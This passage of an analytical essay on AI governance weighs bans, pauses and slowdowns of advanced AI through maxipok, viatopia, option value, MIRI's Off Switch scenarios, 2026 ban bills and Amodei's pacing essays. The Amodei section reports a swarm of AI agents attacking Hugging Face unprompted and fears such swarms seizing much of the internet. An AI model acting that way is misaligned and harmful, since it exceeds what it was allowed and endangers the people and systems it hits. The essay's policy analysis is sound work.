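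Leahy and Gabe called this lying. They also thought it was bad strategy, because each person who kept quiet made it harder for others to speak. They were often told that they were a minority and that most people in AI safety did not want a stop. They blamed this partly on people who publicly praised companies' voluntary safety policies but privately wished that all such work would end. They wanted organisations and company leaders who favoured a stop to say so, and then to cooperate openly on a plan.

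The credibility argument is more serious than the post suggests. An adviser who asks for something a minister considers absurd may not get a second meeting. In the campaign example, if an adviser's frankness lowered the chance of a slowdown by two percentage points, expected value would fall by about one point, which is half the difference between the two evaluators' scores for the whole prohibition campaign.

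Several readers also disputed the charge of dishonesty. One pointed out that a person who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, as long as they don't deny preferring $20. Another asked whether most people at the organisations in question really wanted a stop, and worried that Leahy and Gabe would treat genuine disagreement as concealment. A third, who worked in animal advocacy, doubted that other social movements would have made any progress without compromise.

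The wage example seems right. Someone can argue for a second-best policy without misleading anybody, but letting a minister believe that it is their first choice is misleading, particularly if the minister is trying to find out how worried experts are. Another commenter cited a 2023 Senate hearing in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was asked about his worst fear. He answered that the industry might cause "significant harm to the world", although he had earlier written that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

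A person can be candid about an ideal and still advocate something more moderate. Karnofsky published his ideal, an immediate global pause, in the same post where he explained why he was not campaigning for it. Readers could disagree separately with his ranking, his forecast or his policy. But he was writing for people who already knew the subject, and a newspaper might have reported only the pause. Such candour is probably least risky in writing and in private advice, where there is room to explain how what someone wants differs from what they are asking for.

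### Forecasts that help to make themselves true

Silence about a goal also makes it seem less feasible, because people judge what is feasible partly by what they hear others support. Suppose that seven of a minister's ten advisers favour a prohibition, but five of the seven think it hopeless and don't mention it. The minister hears only two advisers support it and concludes that it is a fringe idea. The five then take the minister's lack of interest as proof that the prohibition was hopeless.

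Gregg Sparkman, Nathan Geiger and Elke Weber (2022) found that Americans greatly underestimate public support for climate policy. In a survey of more than 6,000 people, between 66% and 80% supported various major climate policies, but people guessed on average that only 37% to 43% of Americans did. Anyone who relied on that guess would have thought public opinion was a much bigger obstacle to passing the policies than it was.

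Publicly calling a goal infeasible can therefore help make it so. Imagine that 60 of 100 legislators would vote for a prohibition if they expected it to pass, but would otherwise back a weaker bill to avoid angering donors for nothing. The prohibition fails if their leader announces that it has no chance and passes if the leader announces that the votes are there, so either announcement comes true. Leahy and Gabe made a similar point about the *Overton window*, the range of policies that the public considers acceptable. They told readers who felt trapped by it that they were themselves part of it.

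A leader's optimism helps only when the obstacle is what people expect of one another. If only 40 legislators would ever vote for the prohibition, an optimistic leader loses the vote and some credibility. Optimism will not help inspectors find hidden data centres, or persuade a government that would refuse whatever the others did.

A forecaster can reduce the damage by giving odds and a reason. "A prohibition has about a 5% chance this decade, mainly because two governments don't trust inspections" is as pessimistic as "a prohibition is infeasible". But listeners learn from the first statement what would have to change, and someone who knows how to improve inspections has a reason to speak up.

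## Goals that keep better futures within reach

A foundation that can't get a prohibition or a slowdown this decade could fund something that makes either easier to get in the next one. An *intermediate goal* is a reachable outcome that people pursue because it makes better outcomes possible later. Several writers on the long-term future want people to aim for intermediate goals instead of a final destination. Their proposals differ in how much people must know about futures that nobody can reach yet.

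### Maximising the chance of an acceptable outcome

The simplest proposal is Nick Bostrom's *maxipok*, under which people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Such a catastrophe either ends Earth-originating intelligent life early or permanently and drastically destroys its potential. A permanent worldwide dictatorship could count as one even if everybody survived.

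Maxipok doesn't require a picture of the best world, but judging humanity's "potential" still involves comparisons with unattainable futures. Anyone who calls a permanent dictatorship a catastrophe must believe that people could otherwise have reached something far better. Similarly, someone who thinks humanity needs superintelligence to achieve most of its potential would have to class a permanent global prohibition as an existential catastrophe, while a campaigner for the prohibition would class it as the best of the OK outcomes.

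Dividing futures into two classes also hides the differences within each. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, illustrates this with an imaginary choice. Terrorists have biological weapons that could kill everyone, and governments must decide whether to form a strong world government. Doing so would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less diversity, making civilisation 5% less valuable at all later times. Under maxipok, governments should form the world government. But if a surviving civilisation without it is worth 100, the expected value is 99 (0.99 × 100) without it and 95 with it.

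The paper divides the effect of an action into two parts. Let P be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the average value of the future if people do avoid it. For an action x and a baseline b in which people do nothing useful,

change in expected value = (Pₓ − P_b)K_b + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b).

For the world government, the first part is +1 and the second is −5. Under maxipok, only the first part counts. The world government would be worth having if it reduced civilisation's value by less than 1%, but a loss that small seems very hard to measure.

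Ignoring the second part is safe if nearly all possible futures are either close to worthless or close to some very high value, and nothing people do can produce one in between. The paper calls this assumption *Dichotomy* and rejects it. One defence is that any decent civilisation will eventually work out what is good and do it. But an immortal dictator might work it out and not care, or deliberately avoid hearing the arguments. Another defence is that value has an upper limit, which most surviving civilisations would come close to. Even then, there seems to be no limit to how bad a future can be, so bad futures could still differ enormously. A third is that the best use of resources may be thousands of times better than almost any other, so a future without it is worth almost nothing by comparison. The paper takes no position on this, but notes that different groups may divide the universe's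 resources. If one group controlled 30% and used its share in the best way, the future would get roughly 30% of the possible value.

Maxipok's defenders could also argue that the effects of anything short of catastrophe fade in the long run. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives two reasons to doubt this: advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, and settlers of distant star systems might be able to defend them against any attacker.

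One commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum summary of the paper, thought it attacked too strong a version of the principle. Bostrom had called maxipok "a rule of thumb or a prima facie suggestion", so the commenter argued that one counterexample doesn't refute it and that a critic should offer a rule that works better in practice. The same commenter suspected that most of the bad arrangements people could lock in would leave the world less than a tenth as good as it might have been, and so would count as existential catastrophes anyway. Another commenter thought maxipok easier to coordinate around, since the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world but would struggle to agree on which values to make permanent.

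The last point is a good reason to put maxipok in a treaty, but a weaker reason for a foundation to choose grants by maxipok alone. If Dichotomy is false, as seems likely, people need some idea of how much better one good future would be than another, as well as a line between acceptable and unacceptable futures. That makes rankings of distant outcomes more important than maxipok implied.

### Directions without a destination

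Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, asked how the arrival of superintelligence should change the priorities of rival views of a good society, without choosing between them. Suppose someone thinks governments should now give economic equality an emphasis of X. In the special circumstances Y that superintelligence would create, that person should give it an emphasis of f_Y(X). A socialist and a libertarian start from different values of X, but the same circumstances might move both in the same direction. They called this a *vector field*, which, like a wind map, shows a direction at each point.

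Guaranteed income is one of their examples. If the world economy grew 50- to 75-fold, 5% of its output could pay everyone $40,000 a year. People who oppose such a payment today because of its cost would then have less reason to, even if they care little about equality. Another example is a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. She would share the danger from it, so anyone who cares about fairness has a reason to see that she also shares the benefits.

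The method works only if different ideologies respond in similar ways, because otherwise f would just be a long list of separate answers, one for each ideology.

This approach still relies on a ranking of unattainable outcomes, though less than maxipok does. The authors started from a loosely described objective, a widely appealing future that "ultimately achieves humanity's potential for desirable development". Their directions can also conflict, since they wanted AI to advance quickly enough to benefit people now alive but also wanted developers to be cautious. They accepted that the weight on speed depends on an actor's values, so a government still needs to know what goal its speed or caution is meant to serve.

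The theorem of the second best applies here as well. A set of goals doesn't show which ones people can safely pursue without the others. The paper recommends that whoever governs the transition be both wise and able to act quickly, but a government that became quicker without becoming wiser might do more damage than a slow one.

One of their recommendations, *conditional stabilisation*, concerns which options are feasible. If rivals' failure to cooperate would otherwise cause a catastrophe, somebody must be able to prevent it. For this, it might need to be feasible to form a world government, impose intensive surveillance or suppress dangerous knowledge. Most people would hope never to use such an option, but they might still want somebody to have it.

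### A place on the way

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) advised people to assume that they have almost no idea what the best feasible futures would look like. He thought they could still aim for *viatopia*, a state of the world in which society can guide itself towards a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* compares a society with this aim to a teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do with her life but knows that a good education will help.

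The essay contrasts viatopia with two other approaches. Utopians choose an ideal society and head for it, but later generations have usually found such ideals appalling. Protopians, a term from the writer Kevin Kelly, solve the most urgent problem and then the next, much like Karl Popper's piecemeal engineering. The essay objects that superintelligence would create many enormous problems at once, and a list of urgent problems doesn't settle whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to gain time for security and reflection. On Gaus's landscape, protopians only walk uphill, utopians head for one summit, and supporters of viatopia look for a pass that leads to many summits.

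Forethought described such a place using Rawls's idea of primary goods, the things that rational people want whatever else they want. A society might similarly want wealth, scientific knowledge, very low catastrophic risk and the ability to avoid war, whatever future it was aiming for. It would also need ways for people to reflect on their values and for better arguments to win.

The exact definition depends much more on distant outcomes. A *best feasible* outcome is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, as a well-informed observer would judge today. "Feasible" is used loosely here, since no present actor could secure such an outcome. A viatopia is a society whose expected value is at least 50% of the value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. Suppose the best feasible outcome is worth 1,000, and a society has a 60% chance of an outcome worth 900 and a 40% chance of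 one worth 0. Its expected value is 540, which is above the threshold of 500, so it qualifies.

Now suppose philosophers discover a kind of future worth 10,000, and every society has a one in 5,000 chance of reaching it. This society's expected value rises to about 542. But the best feasible outcome is now worth 10,000, so that expected value has dropped from 54% of the best to about 5%. The society is no longer a viatopia, although its prospects have slightly improved.

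Percentages also need a true zero, which the illustrative scores for the five AI futures don't have. MacAskill puts extinction at roughly zero, but people who expect a great deal of suffering in the future might not. Planners can choose between two positions without the 50% threshold by comparing their expected values directly. They still have to assign some value to futures they can barely describe.

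### Leaving decisions for later

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), part of MacAskill's essay series, recommends keeping options open by having major new laws and global institutions lapse after a fixed period, such as 20 years, unless people renew them. If AI greatly speeds up events, the period could instead depend on how much computation has taken place. Thomas Jefferson similarly argued that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years.

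The essay's historical example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began under interim agreements and after five years started negotiating permanent ones, which took effect four years later. Countries other than the United States were more willing to join because they knew the first terms were temporary.

Other suggestions would delay decisions that might be impossible to reverse:

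- *Space.* Governments could agree not to claim resources beyond Earth for now. The restriction might begin only when the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's, which could make it easier to accept today.
- *Concentrated power.* Developers could train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, and governments could buy military AI from several suppliers.
- *Speed.* A country with a clear lead could keep humans involved in AI research, or decline to pool its companies' computing power.

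The essay warns that many of its ideas may turn out to be misguided or even harmful, and temporary commitments show why. Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium became part of a permanent closure, which an expiry clause might have made less likely. But New START did expire, and nothing replaced it. Expiry is a good default for a rule that people could safely do without while they negotiate another, but it is dangerous for a ban on something irreversible, because a single lapse could let it happen.

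Keeping options open is not neutral, either. The capacity to stabilise the world in an emergency, which Bostrom and colleagues wanted somebody to have, would also let its holder rule the world. It could therefore make it easier to establish the autocracy that Forethought wants to prevent. People can't preserve every option, and to decide which to keep they need a view about where the options lead.

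### Two positions worth the same today

Suppose governments in a race with safeguards can afford only one of two programmes. They could build a system for finding hidden data centres anywhere in the world, or train inspectors to measure how fast work is going at the known laboratories. Either programme would leave them in a race with safeguards, worth 50, for the next ten years. After that, the search system would let them enforce a global prohibition but not a slowdown, because they couldn't tell what the laboratories were doing. The inspectors would let them verify a slowdown but not a prohibition, because the governments couldn't find secret sites.

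| Programme | Value now | What becomes feasible in ten years | First evaluator | Second evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for hidden sites | 50 | Global prohibition | 100 | 60 |
| Inspect known laboratories | 50 | Coordinated slowdown | 85 | 85 |

The first evaluator should choose the search system and the second should choose the inspectors. They agree about everything attainable today, including the value of both programmes over the next ten years. They disagree only about the prohibition, which can't be attained today. Counting options wouldn't help them choose, since each programme adds exactly one.

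This is the strongest case for ranking outcomes that are unattainable today. Earlier, a 1% chance of a prohibition separated the two evaluators by only 0.4 points. Here the difference determines how they spend the next ten years, because what they do now affects what they can do later, as Gilabert's dynamic approach to feasibility implies. The argument doesn't extend to outcomes that will never be attainable, because if no position leads to a prohibition, its score can't make one position better than another.

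Evaluators can sometimes choose a programme before they finish ranking the futures. Suppose a third programme would make both outcomes feasible. If it costs no more and later governments choose well, it is at least as good as either of the others. An undecided evaluator might choose it even if it costs more. Suppose she thinks a prohibition is equally likely to be worth 100 or 60, and expects to learn which within ten years. The search system is worth 80 to her on average and the inspectors 85. With both options available, she would choose the prohibition if it turned out to be worth 100 and the slowdown otherwise, for an average of (100 + 85) / 2 = 92.5. She should therefore give up as much as 7.5 points to keep both options. She still needs rough values for the outcomes, even though she doesn't yet know which is best.

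The example also assumes that later governments will share the evaluator's judgement. Suppose a government might use the search system to seize control of everyone else's computing, an outcome worth 5. If the chance of that is above about 16%, the first evaluator should choose the inspectors instead.

### Not knowing where a position leads

In real decisions, nobody can be sure that ten years of inspections would make a slowdown feasible. Let p be the chance that the search system leads to a prohibition and q the chance that the inspectors lead to a slowdown, with the race continuing at 50 otherwise. The first evaluator should prefer the search system if

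50 + 50p > 50 + 35q,

which means that p must be more than 0.7q. If q is 30%, p must be above 21%. An evaluator who can say only that p is somewhere between 5% and 50% gets no answer from her ranking.

Convergence Analysis, a research organisation, argued that AI governance lacks the clarity to choose between medium-term options because neither experts nor forecasters predict AI developments reliably. In a large survey, experts' answers varied with the wording of the questions. In a tournament on existential risks, skilled forecasters and specialists debated for months, with incentives to persuade one another, and still failed to agree on the risk of extinction from AI. There are also many possible futures to consider. One team listed 14 uncertain features of the world, such as who leads in AI and how quickly it spreads, and found that they could combine in 15,116,544 ways.

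Convergence Analysis recommended testing each strategy against several scenarios instead of relying on one forecast. This approach favours programmes that help in many scenarios, such as training technical staff.

The objection is serious and should make people wary of accepting large losses now for the sake of a distant option, but how much it matters depends on the ranking. The second evaluator prefers the search system only if 10p > 35q. If q is 30%, p would have to exceed 105%, which is impossible, so she should choose the inspectors however little she knows about p. People's choices also affect the position they end up in, even if they refuse to think about it.

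### What specialists were asked in 2022

Agreement among specialists might make up for some of this uncertainty. In October and November 2022, the think tank Rethink Priorities invited 229 people it considered knowledgeable about AI governance and the long-term future to take its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, and 107 responded. The survey asked how they would feel about funding for each of 53 intermediate goals, which it defined as more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a particular intervention. An example from global health would be developing a cheaper malaria vaccine.

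The survey also asked for each person's *theory of victory*, their main plan for how humanity could manage the development of transformative AI and achieve lasting good outcomes. Someone can support an intermediate goal without sharing a funder's theory of victory. For example, supporters of a prohibition and supporters of a slowdown can both want better inspectors.

Rethink Priorities gave the results only to people who requested them, and its public announcement contains no figures on how much respondents agreed about the goals or the theories. Even if they had all agreed, they came from a small community that already shared many assumptions. The survey is also out of date. One of the researchers noted that it came before ChatGPT and the political openings that followed, so later readers might find odd omissions.

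Later work shows little sign of agreement on which theory of victory to pursue. Convergence Analysis found much less published work on these theories than on ways AI could cause a catastrophe. It described two attempts to classify the theories, one with six scenarios and one with five categories that largely overlap with those scenarios. The overlap suggests some agreement about which theories there are to choose from.

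It also proposed that a theory of victory should keep reducing risk instead of holding it at a low level. A constant 1% chance of catastrophe each year adds up to about 63% over a century. If the risk started at 1% and fell by a tenth every year, the total would never exceed about 10%. Two positions that look equally safe this year can therefore give people very different chances of surviving long enough to use the options they have kept open.

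## The dispute over banning, pausing or pacing advanced AI

Convergence Analysis also tried to rank whole strategies. In 2024 it compared three that it thought lay behind most work on AI governance:

- *Cooperative development.* National and international rules favour trustworthy developers, who build AI that protects everyone else from misused or uncontrolled systems.
- *Strategic advantage.* The United States, perhaps with allies, takes control of its AI companies and races to a dominant position.
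- *Global moratorium.* Governments together halt work above some level of capability until safety research and institutions catch up.

It judged them by criteria in order of priority. A strategy should first prevent human extinction and any permanent future in which suffering outweighs flourishing. It should then prevent permanent arrangements that fall far short of what people could have had, such as a stable surveillance state in which most lives are still worth living. After that, it should avoid unnecessarily making even good values permanent, and leave room for moral and political progress.

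The first step of the comparison was to decide which of the three strategies was preferable, assuming all were feasible in principle. The answer depended on how soon transformative AI arrives and on the difficulty of *alignment*, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. Cooperative development did best when alignment was easy and there was plenty of time. The case for strategic advantage was stronger when time was short and alignment was not too hard. If alignment was very hard, a moratorium was the only viable strategy unless transformative AI was still a long way off. The second step was to rank the strategies by how easy they would be to enact, and the moratorium came last.

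The two steps resemble the separation of value and feasibility, but the first step already included some judgments about feasibility. Convergence Analysis ruled out cooperative development when AI is very close, because rivals would have too strong an incentive to race. A planner who accepts this forecast of what others will do, and then marks the strategy down for being hard to enact, counts the same obstacle twice.

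Ease of enactment also had a narrow meaning: how easily people working on AI governance could persuade governments and companies to adopt the strategy. The American and Chinese governments might be able to carry out a moratorium even if no outsider could persuade them to adopt one.

A ranking of strategies by value can't be combined with a ranking by difficulty of enactment without numbers. Suppose that alignment is very hard, so that a moratorium is worth 100, cooperative development 20, and the race that follows if a strategy isn't enacted 10. If cooperative development has an even chance of enactment, pursuing it has an expected value of 15. Pursuing a moratorium has a higher expected value if its chance of enactment is above about 6%. A moratorium could be the hardest strategy to enact whether its chance is 1% or 20%, so the rankings alone don't settle which strategy to pursue.

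The comparison's most useful finding may be that governments that start with cooperative development could still switch to either of the other strategies, while a country that has raced for dominance would find it much harder to win back its rivals' trust. So someone who ranks a moratorium first might still begin with cooperative development.

### An off switch before a halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, is much surer which strategy is best. Its research agenda, Barnett and Scher (2025), *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (by Peter Barnett, not the Matthew Barnett who wrote about indefinite pauses), describes four scenarios for how governments could respond to advanced AI. In the first, countries build an *Off Switch*, the technical, legal and institutional means of stopping dangerous AI work on demand, and later use it for a coordinated *Halt*.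 In the second, the US government races for control of AI worldwide. In the third, governments mostly leave companies alone, and in the fourth, countries hold one another back by threatening to sabotage rival projects. The agenda rates the level of each main risk in these scenarios.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
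| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher favour the Halt because they expect developers to lose control of superintelligence by default, with extinction the likely result. On that view, any path that reaches superintelligence soon is unacceptable, whoever gets there first. They also doubt that the alternatives would achieve their own aims. A national project would have to keep its lead, avoid a war and still solve alignment. Light-touch regulation probably wouldn't last once AI became militarily important. Mutual sabotage would work only while countries could monitor and disrupt one another's projects.

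They want the means for a Halt to be ready "if and when" the political will exists, but they don't predict that governments will agree to one. Most of their questions about the scenario are practical: which chips inspectors must watch, how inspectors can tell what a known data centre is doing, and how governments should respond to an emergency. They admit that a Halt, which might last for decades, would be difficult to implement, would delay AI's benefits and is not a complete strategy.

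This is a clearer treatment of an unattainable goal than the two-step ranking. The Halt is the target, and the Off Switch is an intermediate goal that would also help people who want only a slowdown. But the table has no separate rating for an Off Switch that nobody uses, or for a Halt that only half the capable countries join. A government that started building an Off Switch today might well end up with either outcome. Whoever holds the switch could also abuse it, which may be part of why even the favoured scenario is rated medium for harmful lock-in.

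### Two bills against superintelligence

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), no prominent American politician had called for an outright ban before. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. The Act would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and violators could face up to 20 years in prison. According to the sponsors' press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted, the United States would also seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere.

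Five days after Sanders's announcement, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a British bill that the campaign group ControlAI had drafted. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the bill's definition, which covers AI that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert" or otherwise defeat the authorities. Under the bill, the government could monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources developers would need to build such a system.

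Neither definition is easy to apply. The British one describes what a system could do to a government, which regulators would have to judge before anyone finished building it. The American one is broader. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that can match people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that developers could easily modify to do so. Some models already on sale arguably meet this definition.

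The libertarian magazine Reason made this its main objection. The bill also prohibits any system with at least one of six "precursor" traits, such as the capacity to automate AI research. If, as its sponsors had said, today's models can already do that, the bill would outlaw AI that leading laboratories now use. Reason also objected that the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations.

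This argument is that the bill would produce a different world from the one in its title, not that a ban is infeasible or that a world without superintelligence would be bad. An evaluator who gave "no superintelligence" 100 points might give far fewer to a world that also lacked many of the systems people already use. The sponsors could reply that they meant to stop AI from building AI, as their press release says, but then they should defend the wider ban openly. Casar seems to have moved toward a narrower ban instead. In November he suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI designs better AI, and thought some Republicans might support it.

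Hardly anyone expects either original bill to pass. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the American bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. According to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026), more than 70 members of the British Parliament asked the government to back Sobel's bill, but ministers said it was not the right approach. In Britain, bills from individual members rarely become law. As Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* points out, members often use them to raise awareness and put pressure on ministers. The bills are therefore at least as much public demands as proposals, and one way to judge their success is whether governments adopt milder measures instead.

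### Miotti's case for prohibition

Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, wants governments to ban superintelligence worldwide but leave other AI alone. He argues that nobody could control superintelligence, so it would threaten every country, including the one that built it. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he wrote that merely slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat".

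That is too strong, because a slowdown would reduce the threat if researchers used the extra years to learn how to control such systems, or if governments used them to prepare a treaty. It would do almost nothing only if neither was likely. Miotti and people who want a slowdown disagree mainly about how much anyone could achieve in the time gained.

His argument about feasibility starts from the claim that no government gains from AI it can't control. A guest commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, likewise described a prohibition as something all governments should in principle be able to agree on. But governments have to believe that they would lose control. President Trump said in September that "whoever wins AI wins", which makes sense only if the winner keeps control. A leader who thinks this has a motive to race while others stop, and inspections alone would not remove that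 motive. Persuading such leaders that nobody would win may be the most useful thing a campaign for prohibition can do.

Miotti also argued that time is short. In an essay for the magazine Persuasion, *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), he wrote that building frontier AI, the most capable kind, now takes an industrial effort large enough for governments to monitor. Better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could change that within a few years, and even terrorists might eventually be able to build superintelligence. This is a good reason to hurry, but if monitoring is about to become impossible, even a treaty signed this year would soon be unenforceable unless it also slowed progress in chips and algorithms.

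Mynet, a Turkish news site, quoted him as saying that a national law doesn't solve the problem of someone building superintelligence elsewhere. Either bill alone would therefore produce at best a partial pause. Supporters still need the treaty, and the case for the bills depends largely on whether they would help bring it about.

### Whether a pause could be enforced

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause" on frontier AI. Three of them, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, summarised it in a column in Mint, *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that are practical only for inference, the simpler kind of computation that runs a finished model. Governments would phase out the old chips. People could go on using approved models, and special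 sites under international control might still train new ones for science.

The plan relies on bottlenecks in the supply of chips. The Dutch company ASML makes all of the most advanced machines for printing them, and it buys its mirrors from a single German firm. Anyone cheating would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years to get well beyond today's best models, and would have to persuade inspectors that the chips were doing something else. Eichengreen and colleagues concluded that a global pause is feasible and sustainable, perhaps for a decade or more.

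Their argument answers an official who calls a ban infeasible because nobody could carry it out even if everyone tried, or because it wouldn't last. It does much less to answer one who thinks others will refuse, since the column assumes adequate cooperation. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, an interview with Fithian and Holliday, notes that the American and Chinese governments had so far declined to slow AI through regulation.

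How long the pause could last depends on algorithms as well as chips. Suppose training a model beyond today's frontier takes 300,000 chips, and better algorithms halve this number every year. After ten years, about 300 chips would be enough, and inspectors would have much more trouble finding a room with 300 chips than a data centre with 300,000.

This affects how intrusive a pause would have to be. Matthew Barnett feared that a pause lasting more than a few decades would need a global police state. In the Astral Codex Ten post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander defended a plan to make chip factories, large buyers and data centres register with the government and accept inspections. He compared this to US regulation of addictive medicines such as Xanax, which still costs only $14 a month. Both could be right, because rules like those for medicines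 might be enough while frontier AI needs enormous data centres but far too weak once it doesn't. The case for a ten-year pause therefore doesn't justify a permanent one.

### "Both infeasible and undesirable"

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants to slow AI but not stop it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gave two reasons for changing course that September. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

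Amodei proposed three steps, not necessarily in strict order. Companies would give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible, paying close attention to verification. He thought that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk.

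In a second essay in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company used a much more capable new model to improve its successors. He also wrote that stopping or pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and people can build it safely.

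The two claims need separate arguments, so it matters which one each reason supports.

| Reason | Against a pause that rivals ignore | Against a pause that everyone joins | Evidence that a pause is infeasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritarian states must not build AI first | Strong | None, if everyone complies | Only if those states would refuse or cheat |
| AI has great benefits | Some | Some, and more the longer it lasts | Little |
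| People can build AI safely | Strong, if true | Strong, if true | None |

Amodei's reasons mostly support "undesirable". The first is that an authoritarian state would get there first, but that couldn't happen if every country stopped, so this reason needs a further premise about what China would do. He mentions the benefits of AI as something people would lose, though they might also make governments reluctant to stop. The belief that AI can be safe is a claim about what happens without a pause. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, so he can't mean that his own company is unable to stop.

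He could have argued more strongly for infeasibility by pointing out that governments have not agreed on how to verify a pause and that the US president opposes even a slowdown. But this would also count against his own third step, which depends on the same governments and faces the same verification problem. A slowdown requires each side to give up less, so it should be easier to accept, but it may not be easier to verify. Inspectors could probably tell more easily whether a data centre had stopped training large models than whether a company had waited 60 days before using one for research.

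It is also unclear which kind of pause Amodei thinks undesirable, since Anthropic had said in June that it expected to join a verified slowdown or temporary pause. If it still expects to, he presumably objects to a pause that binds only one side or has no end.

### How supporters of a ban or pause replied

Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar point about China in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He asked Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if all the relevant parties joined. Mowshowitz wrote that if Amodei thought it would still be bad, he should say so and rest his case on the other two reasons. Alexander had already mocked the confusion in Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue in which one speaker keeps proposing an agreement with China and the other keeps replying that America can't pause alone.

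Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagreed with both halves of Amodei's phrase. In July the group had published a plan for the United States and China to delay superintelligence by agreement, for about a decade according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland wanted the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China it was serious, and then to negotiate. If China was determined to race anyway, he thought the United States should resume, but as slowly as it could without losing.

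Lifland thought that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so a domestic slowdown wouldn't be enough. The group's model also suggests that Amodei's measures would gain little time. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic's trial 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks if the company kept it up, and its decision to postpone one training run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts, but if they are even roughly right, Amodei's legislation would need much longer waiting periods to provide the year or two he wanted.

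Politicians and lawyers doubted that Anthropic would fight for even these measures. Casar answered that "laws are better" than blog posts and repeated his call for a ban. In a report by Common Dreams, a progressive news site, Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI called the essay very good but said Anthropic had supported only one federal bill, which did little of what the essay proposed. Two researchers at the AI Futures Project worried that approving models case by case would amount to "safety-washing", because nobody can reliably measure how dangerous a model is. If so, a slowdown could make a ban less likely by convincing people that the problem was under control.

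### Asking companies to stop alone

People who agree that a global pause would be best also disagree about what campaigners should demand in the meantime. Alexander supports a global pause but objects to a strategy he calls SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Its supporters tell companies and countries to stop even if their rivals continue, and tell employees to resign. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz summarises Alexander as arguing that a global pause probably won't happen, and that much of humanity's chance of survival depends on how careful the leading companies are without one. On this view, driving worried people out of those companies would make a pause more likely but leave the companies less careful if no pause happens.

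Mowshowitz disagrees, mainly because he thinks people who might be helping to kill everyone should stop unless they have a very good reason not to. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thinks Alexander attacked a weak version of the unilateral pause. His *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) describes a company that stops improving its models, moves staff to alignment and its existing products, and resumes if nobody follows.

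A trial pause of this kind can be worth a small chance of success. On the scores used earlier, a lasting lone pause costs 20 points compared with a race with safeguards, worth 50. Suppose a short trial costs only 2 points, and that rivals will certainly race unless somebody goes first. With a chance *p* that they follow and everyone stops, the trial is worthwhile if

100p + 48(1 − p) > 50,

which means that *p* must be more than about 4%. A company that lost its best staff or customers during the trial would need better odds.

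Irving also questioned whether companies find it easier to promise a conditional pause. A company that promises to stop if others do must later decide whether they have, based on ambiguous evidence that companies seldom act on. A company that simply stops can define the pause to suit its own teams and work out with others later how to make it stricter. This criticism is fair, and conditional promises look better in a calculation that assumes everyone knows when the condition holds.

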